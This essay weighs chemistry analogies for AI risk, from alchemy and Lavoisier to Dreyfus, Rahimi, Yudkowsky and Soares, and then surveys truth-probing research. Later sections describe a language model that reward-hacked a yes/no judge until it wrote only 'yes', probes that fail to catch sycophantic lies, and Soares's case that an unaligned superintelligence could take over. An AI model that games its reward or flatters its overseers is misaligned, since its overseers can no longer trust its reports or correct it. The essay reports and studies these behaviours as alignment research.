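# Comparing AI risk with chemistry: alchemy, mustard gas, fertiliser and what they suggest about the timing and kind of harm

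## How alchemy became chemistry, and how an argument from analogy works

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from the history of chemistry. Some compare AI researchers with alchemists, the experimenters who spent well over a thousand years trying to turn cheap metals into gold. Others compare AI with mustard gas, a blistering agent that the German army first used in 1917, or with products such as synthetic fertiliser, which greatly increased harvests but caused damage to rivers and coasts that built up over decades.

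Comparisons between AI and chemistry are used to suggest when AI might cause harm and what kind of harm to expect. The alchemy comparison suggests that people are handling something they do not understand. Poison gas suggests quick, deliberate harm, and fertiliser suggests slow harm that nobody intends. Each comparison also relies on the history of chemistry. The popular account, in which scientists replaced deluded gold-seekers once people began weighing their materials, is wrong in ways that affect the argument.

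### What alchemists did and achieved

Western alchemy began in Hellenized Egypt in the first few centuries of the Common Era, according to a review in Distillations, a magazine on the history of chemistry. Its best-known aim was chrysopoeia, making gold from base metals, which many alchemists hoped to do with a substance they called the Philosophers' Stone. They often wrote in code, which later led some readers to take the texts for spiritual allegory. The historians of science William Newman and Lawrence Principe disagree with that reading. According to *Alchemy*, an online notebook entry, they worked out laboratory procedures from the texts, followed them, and got the results the alchemists had described. *Alchemy* treats this as conclusive evidence against the allegorical reading of early modern European alchemy, though not of alchemy everywhere.

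Alchemy produced many useful things. Discover's *Isaac Newton, World's Most Famous Alchemist* lists new alloys, acids, pigments and apparatus for distillation. The Hamburg alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in 1669 by boiling down urine in search of the philosopher's stone.

Alchemists also had theories. Many thought that metals grew out of two principles, which they called mercury and sulphur. *An Introduction to Chemical Knowledge in the Early Modern World* (Eddy, Mauskopf and Newman, 2014) also describes a working kind of atomism: alchemists treated a substance as indivisible if no laboratory operation broke it down, and they could recover it from mixtures that looked uniform. So they had a good deal of theory, much of it wrong, and a goal that no furnace could achieve. Anyone who says that AI is alchemy ought to say whether AI is in that condition or has no theory at all.

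For most of the seventeenth century, people did not distinguish alchemists from chemists. Newman and Principe (1998), in *Alchemy vs. chemistry*, studied how the century's writers used the two words and found that they did not generally reserve "alchemy" for gold-making until the century's end, "if even then". They proposed the old spelling "chymistry" for the undivided field, and other historians have adopted it. Robert Boyle, whose *The Sceptical Chymist* (1661) helped earn him the title of first modern chemist, was convinced that the philosopher's stone was real. Discover reports that Isaac Newton got his recipe for it from Boyle. The new mechanical physics gave neither man a reason to stop pursuing transmutation because, as Principe (2015) points out in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, if all bodies consist of one universal matter, then any substance might turn into any other.

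### How gold-making left chemistry

Gold-making dropped out of chemistry, and in France this happened quite suddenly, in the 1720s. Principe finds no evidence that a new theory or experiment had ruled it out, and a good deal of evidence against that explanation. The theoretical arguments against transmutation were much the same as in the thirteenth century, but chemistry's social position had changed. The Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris, which Louis XIV's minister Colbert founded in 1666, gave chemists state money and a public role, and its administrators worried about a subject that the public linked with fraud, counterfeiting and poison.

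Wilhelm Homberg, the Académie's chief chemist from 1691 to 1715, made this worse. He worked on transmutation throughout his career and claimed in the Académie's own journal to have turned some mercury into gold. After his death, the Académie's secretary, Bernard de Fontenelle, declared in a eulogy that Homberg was too capable to have wanted the philosophers' stone. Then in 1722 Homberg's student Etienne-François Geoffroy read a paper on the tricks of fraudulent gold-makers, such as crucibles with gold under a false bottom. He had copied most of it from a book of 1617, and it contained no research, though historians have often cited it as what finally ended alchemy. Principe interprets the paper as public relations, because Geoffroy read it at a public assembly soon after a banking collapse had set off a rumour that the Regent of France had ordered the academicians to make gold.

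Principe does not claim that this was the only cause, and his evidence is for Paris. Interest in gold-making lasted longer elsewhere. *Alchemists ancient and modern* (The Economist, 2011), which draws on his research, reports that some respectable chymists were still seeking the secret as late as 1760. Even in France, the interest seems to have continued in private. Eddy and colleagues summarise a later essay in which Principe finds that prominent chemists after Geoffroy were still interested in gold-making, and that one of them may have had a laboratory for it.

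French chemistry had salaries, institutions and a respectable name half a century before it had a much better account of its materials. That complicates any attempt to infer from history how a field like AI matures.

### Lavoisier, the periodic table and the dye industry

The leading theory in the meantime came from the German physician Georg Ernst Stahl. He held that anything combustible contains a fire-substance, phlogiston, and gives it off when it burns. In his theory, a metal was a combination of phlogiston and a calx, the powder left after roasting (now called an oxide). Roasting drove the phlogiston out. Heating the calx with charcoal, which he considered rich in phlogiston, put it back and restored the metal. The theory explained burning, rusting and smelting in the same way. It also had alchemical roots. In an essay that Eddy and colleagues introduce, Newman traces Stahl's theory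 of matter through the German chymist Johann Joachim Becher back to Boyle.

Metals gain weight when they turn to calx, which was hard to square with Stahl's theory that they lose something. In 1772 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier found that sulphur and phosphorus also gain weight when they burn, and he suspected that the air was responsible. His method was to close the vessel and weigh everything. In 1774 he heated tin in sealed glass. Some of the metal turned to calx, but the total weight didn't change. The weight rose only when he broke the seal and air rushed in, so the tin had taken its extra weight from the air inside.

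In a later experiment, Lavoisier ran the change in both directions. He heated mercury for twelve days in contact with about 50 cubic inches of air. A red calx formed, the air shrank by 7 or 8 cubic inches, and the remaining air put out a candle. He then heated the 45 grains of calx more strongly and got back 41½ grains of mercury, together with 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. This gas was the part of the air that the calx had taken up. Joseph Priestley, an English chemist, had already obtained it in 1774 and explained it as air without phlogiston. Lavoisier named it oxygen, and could now explain burning without appealing to phlogiston.

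In 1787 Lavoisier and three colleagues published a new system for naming compounds by their composition. Oil of vitriol became sulphuric acid, and flowers of zinc became zinc oxide. His 1789 textbook listed 33 simple substances, meaning those that nobody had yet managed to decompose. The alchemists had used a similar test. The list wrongly included light and heat. The name oxygen, which means "acid-former", also reflects his mistaken belief that all acids contain it.

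Older histories treated all this as the birth of chemistry. The historian Frederic Holmes objected in 1989 that chemists had been making steady progress on salts and plant materials long before Lavoisier, so Lavoisier reformed large areas of an existing science. Eddy and colleagues report that historians have since moved towards describing a series of chemical revolutions, driven partly by miners, apothecaries and manufacturers.

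Eighty years later, in 1869, the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the sixty-odd known elements by atomic weight, so that similar ones recurred at intervals, and left gaps where the pattern implied undiscovered elements. Gallium filled one gap in 1875, scandium another in 1879 and germanium a third in 1886, all with properties close to those he had predicted. Nobody could explain why the pattern held until the development of atomic physics in the twentieth century.

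Companies were selling the products of chemistry before chemists could fully explain them. In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old English student, tried to make the malaria drug quinine from a coal-tar product and got a purple dye instead. He went into business with it almost at once, but chemists did not settle the structure of the dye's main components until 1994. German firms founded in the 1860s, including Bayer, Hoechst and BASF, came to dominate the dye trade. They hired many trained chemists and expanded from dyes into drugs, ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, and, during the First World War, poison gas.

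The mustard gas and fertiliser comparisons start from this industry, which had research laboratories, a theory of composition and a periodic table. The alchemy comparison starts from a period more than a century earlier. Someone who uses both is comparing AI to chemistry at two different stages, which may be reasonable but needs to be justified. Perkin's dye also makes the difference between the stages less clear, since people went on making and selling substances they could not explain long after anyone called them alchemists.

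### The steps of the argument

An argument from analogy is an inference that because two things share some features, a further feature of the first also holds of the second. Philosophers call the first thing the source and the second the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form in three lines:

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
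2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target also has that feature, or one similar to it.

In this analogy, alchemy is the source and AI is the target. The shared feature is that practitioners use trial and error to get results they cannot fully explain. The inferred feature depends on who is arguing. It might be that AI researchers will never reach their main goal, that they will reach it and lose control of the result, or that a proper science will follow in time. The first two lines of the argument do not determine which of these to infer.

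A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that weakens or blocks the inference. For instance, an alchemist's exploding flask hurt the people near the furnace, but a company can release a faulty AI model to millions of users in a day.

The number of similarities is a poor guide to the strength of an argument from analogy. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, take their light from it, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. But neither having a moon nor turning on an axis produces life, and Reid knew almost nothing about air or water on Mars. The shared features have to be relevant to the inferred one, which usually means that they help to cause it in the source. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link of this kind in any acceptable analogical argument in science.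 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls her condition roughly right but too strict, since a strong statistical correlation can sometimes be enough.

So a person who compares AI with alchemy needs to show that alchemy failed, or was dangerous, because alchemists didn't understand the mechanisms involved. The history leaves room for doubt. Alchemists failed to make gold because no chemical process can turn one element into another, and with a better theory they would have known to give up. We can only find out whether AI faces a similar barrier by studying AI itself.

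Reid's critics also disagreed about how good his argument was. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, found it suggestive because Reid claimed only that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose there was life elsewhere. An analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation without establishing how much more probable the idea is. A comparison with mustard gas, for example, might give a government good reason to look into a danger without showing whether the odds are one in ten or one in ten thousand.

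In the best cases, an analogy leads to a test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to check. This kind of test is not safe when the inferred feature is a catastrophe.

### Reference classes, dual use and the two kinds of harm

Some people prefer to estimate the risk by counting cases. They choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar to the new one, and take a base rate from how many of those technologies did serious harm and how soon. Bhide (2024), a writer on innovation, groups AI with steam engines, telephony, antibiotics and vaccines, which many people developed gradually, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. Someone who starts from a list of new weapons will get a much worse rate. Choosing between these classes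 requires deciding which similarities are relevant, which is the same problem that Reid had.

Knowledge or a product is dual-use if it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. The standard example from chemistry is synthetic ammonia, which goes into both fertiliser and explosives. Andrew Miller writes in his newsletter Changing Lanes that almost any technology with a constructive use also has a destructive one. If he is right, we learn little about AI just by calling it dual-use. It matters more how much work it takes to get from the peaceful use to the harmful one, and how many people can do that work.

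Sudden harm occurs mostly within days or months, before institutions can respond. Gradual harm accumulates over years or decades through many small contributions. Both terms describe the pace of the harm once it has begun, not how long it takes to begin. For example, chemists had made mustard gas by 1860 and no army used it until 1917, but its harm was sudden because it then injured thousands of soldiers within weeks.

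It therefore helps to distinguish the pace of harm from the diffusion lag, the time between a technology's invention and its wide use. Another question is whether a warning shot comes first, meaning a limited accident or misuse that reveals the danger before a much larger one.

### Who has made which comparison

Writers have mostly drawn these comparisons one at a time, and the same source has served opposite ends. The essayist Alexey Guzey, for example, uses alchemy for a hopeful point: that work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, is turning into a science. Other examples, in order of date:

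- 1965: The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, used alchemy to argue that early successes had misled AI researchers.
- December 2017: Ali Rahimi of Google told a leading AI conference that "machine learning has become alchemy", and Yann LeCun of Facebook objected, as Synced (2017) reported.
- February 2018: Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) took up the dispute and applied the same word to cryptography before it had a theory.
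- October 2021: A column in Quanta Magazine (2021) asked whether AI is the new alchemy, and whether that would be such a bad thing.
- April 2024: Bhide placed AI among slowly evolving technologies, including vaccines.
- October 2024: Miller (2024), in *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I*, drew lessons for AI from three products of industrial chemistry.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used alchemy to argue that nobody is ready to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks.
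- August 2026: Nautilus' *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026), an essay by a scientist whose AI-written code had misled him, placed AI in a "pre-chemistry era" and recommended the alchemists' habits of checking and recording.

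## The view that AI is alchemy, built without a theory

The word "alchemy" covers at least three separate claims about AI. Hubert Dreyfus meant that early successes were no sign of progress towards the field's goal. Ali Rahimi meant that machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, relied on tricks that nobody could explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean that people who build a superintelligence without a science of minds will probably kill everyone. Dreyfus's claim is in tension with theirs, since a field that can't reach its goal won't produce a superintelligence.

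### Dreyfus: early success and a distant goal

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. RAND later hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI programme that Simon ran with Allen Newell. Brey (2001) reports that the contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND.

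Dreyfus reviewed the field area by area and repeatedly found an early success followed by a stall. Newell and Simon's chess program, which they wrote with J. C. Shaw, lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic book, but by 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and the main result was a better understanding of how complicated language is.

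Dreyfus thought the reason was that a digital computer had to enumerate possibilities, which multiply exponentially in chess, while people can narrow them down first. A chess player who notices that a rook is undefended hasn't checked every piece in turn. Cues from all over the board, which the player never lists, make one area look promising before the player starts to work through moves. People also pick out what is essential in a problem, and they can leave a word's meaning vague until the situation requires something more exact. Dreyfus therefore expected computers to do well at noughts and crosses, draughts and simple logic, to manage only a little in chess, and to get nowhere with ordinary language or everyday judgement.

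His argument has three steps:

1. Programs succeeded first on tasks that a computer can do by enumeration.
2. Human-level intelligence also requires tasks that people do in other ways, which digital computers cannot copy.
3. Success on the early tasks is therefore no evidence of progress towards human-level intelligence.

By the field's own definition of progress, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree was on his way to the moon.

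Dreyfus discussed the alchemists only near the end of his paper. He wrote that after they distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, they refused for centuries to believe that lead would not become gold. This is harsh, because their theory of matter gave them decent reasons to continue. But he was careful to say that nobody can transmute metals "on the chemical level", and physicists had by then been doing it with nuclear reactions for decades. Read this way, the analogy implies that the researchers' method will fail but leaves open whether another would succeed. Dreyfus likewise thought that the harder tasks in AI would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and that the only existing prototype was the brain.

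Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously, according to Brey. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter on whether Simon had hidden the difficulties.

Dreyfus was right about the dates, since no computer was world chess champion in 1967 and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997. He has been mostly wrong about the barrier. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of course slides from May 2024, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four areas that Dreyfus had examined. He judged that neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that adjust during training, now outperform humans in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. AI systems have since improved a great deal at mathematics and programming.

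One defence of Hubert Dreyfus is that the programs he attacked in 1965 were mainly symbolic, whereas the recent successes come from neural networks. In a later essay, he and Stuart Dreyfus describe these as two early schools of AI, one that worked with symbols and logic and one that simulated the interactions of neurons. Hubert was right that hand-written rules would stall on language and images. But he had also claimed that no digital computer could cope with ambiguity, because it handles only discrete and definite information. Neural networks run on digital computers, so he had mistaken a limit of symbolic programming for a limit of the computer itself.

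A similar argument has come back in discussions of superintelligence. A 2022 post on the blog New Savanna discusses whether superintelligence is a modern philosopher's stone, a goal that makes sense only within a mistaken picture of the world. The post relies on an essay by Kevin Kelly, who argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that nobody has shown that its upper limit is far above human level. This may be right, but Dreyfus studied the programs of his day in detail and still put the limit in the wrong place, so a general argument that there is a limit somewhere shouldn't carry much weight.

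### Rahimi and LeCun: tricks before theory

Rahimi was criticising a field whose methods worked. He gave the talk to accept the "test of time" award, which he and Ben Recht had won at the NIPS conference for an older paper. Others in the industry had also used the word "alchemy". New Savanna quotes Eric Horvitz, who oversaw much of Microsoft's AI work, describing the field's work as "a kind of alchemy".

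Days after the talk, Recht (2017) wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that neither man had meant "alchemy" as an insult. They meant a way of working that produces practical results. One of their examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a neural network. They admired it and said it worked amazingly well, but they didn't know why. Another was gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which changes a network's settings little by little to reduce its errors. Adding the same numbers in a different order could make training produce a very different result.

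Designers also adjust their models until gradient descent can train them. Another procedure that reduces training error faster can do worse on new data, because nobody adjusted the models to suit it. So the success of gradient descent doesn't show that the method itself is special.

Rahimi and Recht wanted researchers to run more experiments that were simple and controlled, like those physicists do, but said they weren't asking the field to slow down. At a later conference in Vancouver, according to the news article *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed deleting the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked.

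One of their examples supports the advice. Rahimi had described a case in which training failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague then traced the failure to an ordinary bug. The change had rounded a single setting from 0.999 to 1, so the program kept dividing by zero.

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. In his account, engineers almost always get a device working before anyone has a theory of it. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten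 years. The networks often worked, but there was no guarantee that training would succeed.

In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blogger who had enjoyed the talk replied that LeCun was arguing against points Rahimi hadn't made. That seems right, since Rahimi and Recht didn't want anyone to give up methods that work, and LeCun agreed that the field needed better theory. LeCun's historical argument matters more as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who do want people to stop.

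### Yudkowsky and Soares: no second attempt

The eleventh chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about how AI companies are trying to align a superintelligence. In its online supplement, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, they list some of the questions it answers, such as how ready the companies are, where interpretability fits in, and whether people could simply direct AI to solve the problem. The argument behind the chapter's title goes roughly as follows:

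1. AI companies produce their models by training and cannot explain how the results work.
2. Without that understanding, nobody can reliably make a superintelligence pursue what its developers intend.
3. A superintelligence with other aims would probably kill everyone, so its makers would get no second attempt.
4. Building one in the present state of knowledge is therefore likely to be fatal.

Alchemy supports the first two premises at most, by showing that clever people can work for centuries without the knowledge they need. It doesn't support the third, which depends on AI systems acting on aims of their own, which chemicals cannot do. The outcomes also differ, because alchemists never made gold, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI companies will build the very powerful system they want and be unable to control it. A closer chemical parallel would be an alchemist who succeeded in making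 an explosive.

### Soares's three obstacles

Soares (2023) had made a longer case two years earlier in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, which begins with the claim that AI used to be a science. Early researchers tried to develop a theory of cognition and failed. Most of their successors no longer try, because they get better results by training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He made an exception for interpretability researchers, whose work he thought might become the foundation of a science of artificial minds.

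One commenter replied that, by this reasoning, aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. Another pointed out that some early researchers did succeed. George Boole was investigating the laws of thought when he invented Boolean algebra, and Geoffrey Hinton took up neural networks because he wanted to know how brains work. Soares's defenders restated his claim more modestly, saying that AI used to be a failed science and that now hardly anyone attempts the science. One compared machine learning with ancient cookery and medicine, because its practitioners can't predict or explain what a particular system does.

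The first obstacle Soares describes is that research on aiming an AI probably also helps people make it more powerful. He expects the inside of a language model to be a mess of hacks and coincidences. Someone who untangled the mess to aim the system would also see where it is inefficient and makes mistakes, probably before seeing how to aim it, so alignment would always be catching up.

The best objection to this in the comments is that making a network behave well in new situations takes a different kind of understanding from rewriting it as an efficient machine. The first requires a design and a training plan that reliably produce certain broad properties, while the second requires detailed knowledge of the network's algorithms. If researchers can study the broad properties separately, alignment research needn't do much to help people build more powerful AI. Another commenter knew of several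 such projects, including his own, but didn't have high hopes that any would work in time.

The second obstacle is that officials would have to tell real solutions from fake ones, even if governments halted AI progress and issued licences to those who might continue. Soares can imagine this working in a mature science. Several teams would have competing theories, and each would have proved itself by predicting strange faults in advance, or by hand-writing small programs that do what previously only a trained network could. Officials could then follow the scientists' consensus. But he expects something more like a circus, in which one company points out how rarely its model says bad words, another reports that its model can't yet deceive people, and a third promises to have AI systems solve the problem. He thinks the correct answer is that nobody knows nearly enough yet, and he expects no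 applicant to say so. He would rather people stopped entirely and looked for another route to the same benefits, such as copying human minds into computers.

The commenters disagreed about how strong the companies' evidence is. One noted that developers can write down an abstract principle such as freedom and use a model's grasp of it to train the model's behaviour, which suggests that the model understands the concept. Soares thinks convincing moral answers mostly show an ability to predict what people want to hear. A commenter who agreed with him added that you can learn what a black box will do with power only by giving it power or by understanding it thoroughly. If outward behaviour is good evidence of what a system will pursue, officials have a basis for their decisions, and a licensing scheme looks much less hopeless.

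The third obstacle is that a theory of AI minds would have to work on the first attempt that matters. Soares compares this with choosing a dictator. You could make Bob mock dictator of his town and watch whether he abuses the job, but the townspeople can still beat him up, and he would have quite different options if he commanded the army. Similarly, researchers can test an AI only in conditions where it can't take over, and they need an untested theory to judge whether the results will carry over to conditions where it can. Even excellent theories can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions in many areas, but anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The only hints of this failure were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

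A commenter who had talked with Soares for over 100 hours in the previous year still wanted a rigorous argument. Soares assumes that powerful AI systems will behave as if they care about outcomes, and the commenter asked what this means in terms of computer science. KataGo, for instance, beats people at the board game Go but doesn't try to stop them switching it off. Someone else replied that KataGo would first need some model of being switched off, which is a fair answer about KataGo but not the rigorous argument the commenter wanted.

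Soares also compares AI training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for ice cream. He expects training to give AI systems similarly odd aims. Several commenters rejected the comparison because evolution works on genes, which affect what a brain learns only indirectly, while training changes the network itself. Others defended it as a simple example of how selecting for something may not produce a creature that wants it.

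### Whether early failures were survivable

The natural reply to Soares is LeCun's history, in which people built lenses, steam engines and aircraft before they had the theory, and things mostly turned out well. But this depended on how the devices failed. A badly ground lens gave a blurred image, which hurt nobody and made the fault obvious at once. Steam boilers burst and killed many people in the nineteenth century, but the victims were close by, and other engineers could examine the wreckage and build a stronger boiler. They had plenty of time to learn this way, since steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824.

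A commenter on Soares's essay wrote that the Wright brothers spent most of their effort on making better gliders. By this account, they followed the published aerodynamic data, found that a lot of it was wrong and built up their own. Once the glider was good enough, they quickly solved the problem of control. The commenter had seen the brothers held up as a model for alignment, on the grounds that they worked out reliable steering while rivals fitted engines and crashed. The commenter's account counts somewhat against LeCun, since the Wrights were doing careful aerodynamics before they had an aeroplane. It counts more against Soares, because it suggests that people may need a capable system before they can learn to steer it.

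Still, the Wrights could learn from gliders because a glider crash killed one person at most. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and others carried on with the work.

Many failures of AI models have been just as instructive and less harmful. The commenter who defended the gliders had trained a language model using a second model's yes-or-no answers to questions about the first model's text. The second model was more likely to answer yes if the text already contained the word "yes". So the first model became a little more agreeable, then began every sentence with some kind of yes, and finally wrote nothing else. Nobody was harmed, and the cause was easy enough to find.

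The commenter then ranked four remedies. The usual one is to stop training early, but by then the model has already begun to learn the wrong goal. Averaging the trained model with the original works better, and is probably good enough for most models. The commenter conceded that averaging would not work for a superintelligence, because the developers would have to create a misaligned one before repairing it.

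LeCun's reply therefore holds for systems whose failures people can survive and learn from, as most AI models so far have been. For a superintelligence, it depends on whether a single failure could kill everyone, and whether smaller failures beforehand would be similar enough to give warning. Soares thinks a single failure could kill everyone and that the smaller ones would be a poor guide. Steam engines can't settle either point, and LeCun's list could only include devices whose first failures left survivors.

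### What a lack of theory implies about timing

Nobody understands intelligence, but that doesn't guarantee that dangerous AI is far off. Some people find the lack of a theory reassuring because they assume that nobody can build what they don't understand. Alchemists, however, made strong acids and phosphorus without a correct theory of combustion. By the usual account, Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder in the ninth century while looking for an elixir of life, some nine hundred years before Lavoisier explained burning.

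The alchemists never made gold, so the lack of a theory is also compatible with a very long wait. The comparison with alchemy doesn't show what AI systems can do or how fast that is changing, and any estimate of a date has to be based on both.

The history of chemistry also gives some reason to doubt that a theory would make AI safe. The chemists who made high explosives and poison gas knew far more about their materials than any alchemist had. This part of the history fits Soares's first obstacle, that understanding brings power before it brings control, better than it fits the hope that AI will become safe once it stops being alchemy.

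## The view that AI is turning into a science, as alchemy did

Alchemy eventually gave way to chemistry, and some people expect AI research to mature in the same way. Alexey Guzey's *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* (2023) makes this case for alignment. Guzey had dismissed the field for years because he thought it had no clear problems, no agreed way to show progress and no results. He became more hopeful partly because other fields had looked just as bad shortly before they succeeded. In 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might be one to ten million years away, and the Wright brothers flew two months later. Neural networks disappointed almost everyone for decades, until computers were powerful enough.

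So a long record of failure is weak evidence that a field will go on failing. But Guzey picked fields that recovered, and people also spent centuries on perpetual-motion machines without success. Alchemy is a less encouraging example than the other two, since the alchemists never made gold. Guzey acknowledges this and points to the useful things they learned instead. Similar by-products would be little comfort in alignment if researchers learned a great deal about language models but still couldn't control a very capable one.

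He writes, "I don't actually know if alignment is turning into 'chemistry' right now", and he calls the work a gamble worth taking.

A more modest version of the hope is that alignment first needs a theory like Stahl's phlogiston, which was wrong but definite enough for Lavoisier's weighings to count against it. Alignment researchers have several loose concepts but no shared theory that definite, so even a wrong one might be progress. The paper that persuaded Guzey turned out to be roughly this kind of wrong but definite theory.

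### A method for finding what a model "believes"

Guzey thought the central problem was how to evaluate an AI system when nobody understands what it is doing. He knew of no practical progress on this problem before *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022).

A language model can give a false answer even when its network contains the information for a true one. It may be imitating a common human error, or its training may have rewarded answers that merely looked right. Burns and colleagues tried to get the information directly from the activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Their method has four steps:

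1. Take a yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the two words themselves no longer separate the data.
3. Train a probe, a very simple classifier, to turn each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right.
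4. Keep the probe whose two probabilities come closest to adding up to one while staying far from one half.

If *p* is the probability for the "Yes" version and *q* the probability for the "No" version, the probe minimises the average of (*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)². The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method assumes that truth has this structure and that few other features of a text do.

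Over ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% when the researchers took the model's own answers and corrected for its bias towards one of them. A probe trained with the right answers, which the method does not use, reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the method's accuracy. We would expect this if the method detects information the model holds about the right answer, and not just the answer it is about to give. However, the misleading prompts did not affect most of the models tested, so this evidence comes from a single model.

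### What the critics found

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the method's formula cannot distinguish truth from other properties. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, however silly, a probe can answer *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 for every question in one group, and *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 for every question in the other. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the best possible score.

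This shows only that such probes exist, so the team tested whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The probes had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but now they did no better than chance, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general outlook without stating her answer, and almost half the probes still learned her view on the affected questions.

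The Alice experiments are more worrying than the banana experiments because language models learn from text by people who disagree. The models therefore represent many points of view, and a probe may recover one of these instead of the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated unsupervised methods to have the same problem.

So the result did not show what Guzey thought it did. It still gives the hopeful view some support, because the claim was exact enough for critics to refute within a year, using a few lines of algebra and two irrelevant words.

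Later researchers still accept the broad idea that knowledge is often present in a model before the model reliably expresses it, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites the 2022 paper as evidence for it. But probes don't detect that knowledge reliably. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they work well across definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements but fail almost entirely on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. On those lies, probes score about 0.55, while guessing would score 0.5. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes also get much worse when a statement takes a few more steps to work out.

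One reason for such failures is the choice of training examples. If in every example the model gives the answer it was told to give, a probe cannot distinguish that answer from the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe can fail even though the truth can still be recovered from the activations.

Methods that don't use human labels have also had some success. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that did well on a task where pretrained models are far better than people, whose labels were right only 60% of the time. It failed when the experimenters secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, since no model could infer that preference without such labels.

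The probes do worst on models that might be flattering their overseers, which is the case where an overseer would most want a lie detector. The network often contains the information, but nobody yet has a dependable way to identify it as the model's own view.

### Prediction before building

By the late nineteenth century, chemists could predict undiscovered substances, used shared measures, and could repeat each other's work from published accounts. These achievements give a rough standard for judging the AI research of 2025 and 2026.

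Mendeleev's prediction of gallium is the best-known example of the first. He expected an atomic weight of about 68 and a density near 5.9, and the measured values are 69.7 and 5.9.

The nearest equivalent in AI comes from interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched inside Anthropic's AI models for concepts that a model was in a position to mention, whether or not it did. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would change how likely the model is to produce each word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. It gives a ranked list of words for any point in the model's processing. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which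 appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers could also change these concepts. They replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French and named the franc, not the peseta, as the old currency. However, it still continued the passage in Spanish.

They concluded that the model reasons with the same small set of representations it uses for things it might say. If so, training a model only on what it would say when interrupted and asked to reflect should also change its behaviour when nobody interrupts. The team trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted, and its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations improved. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement.

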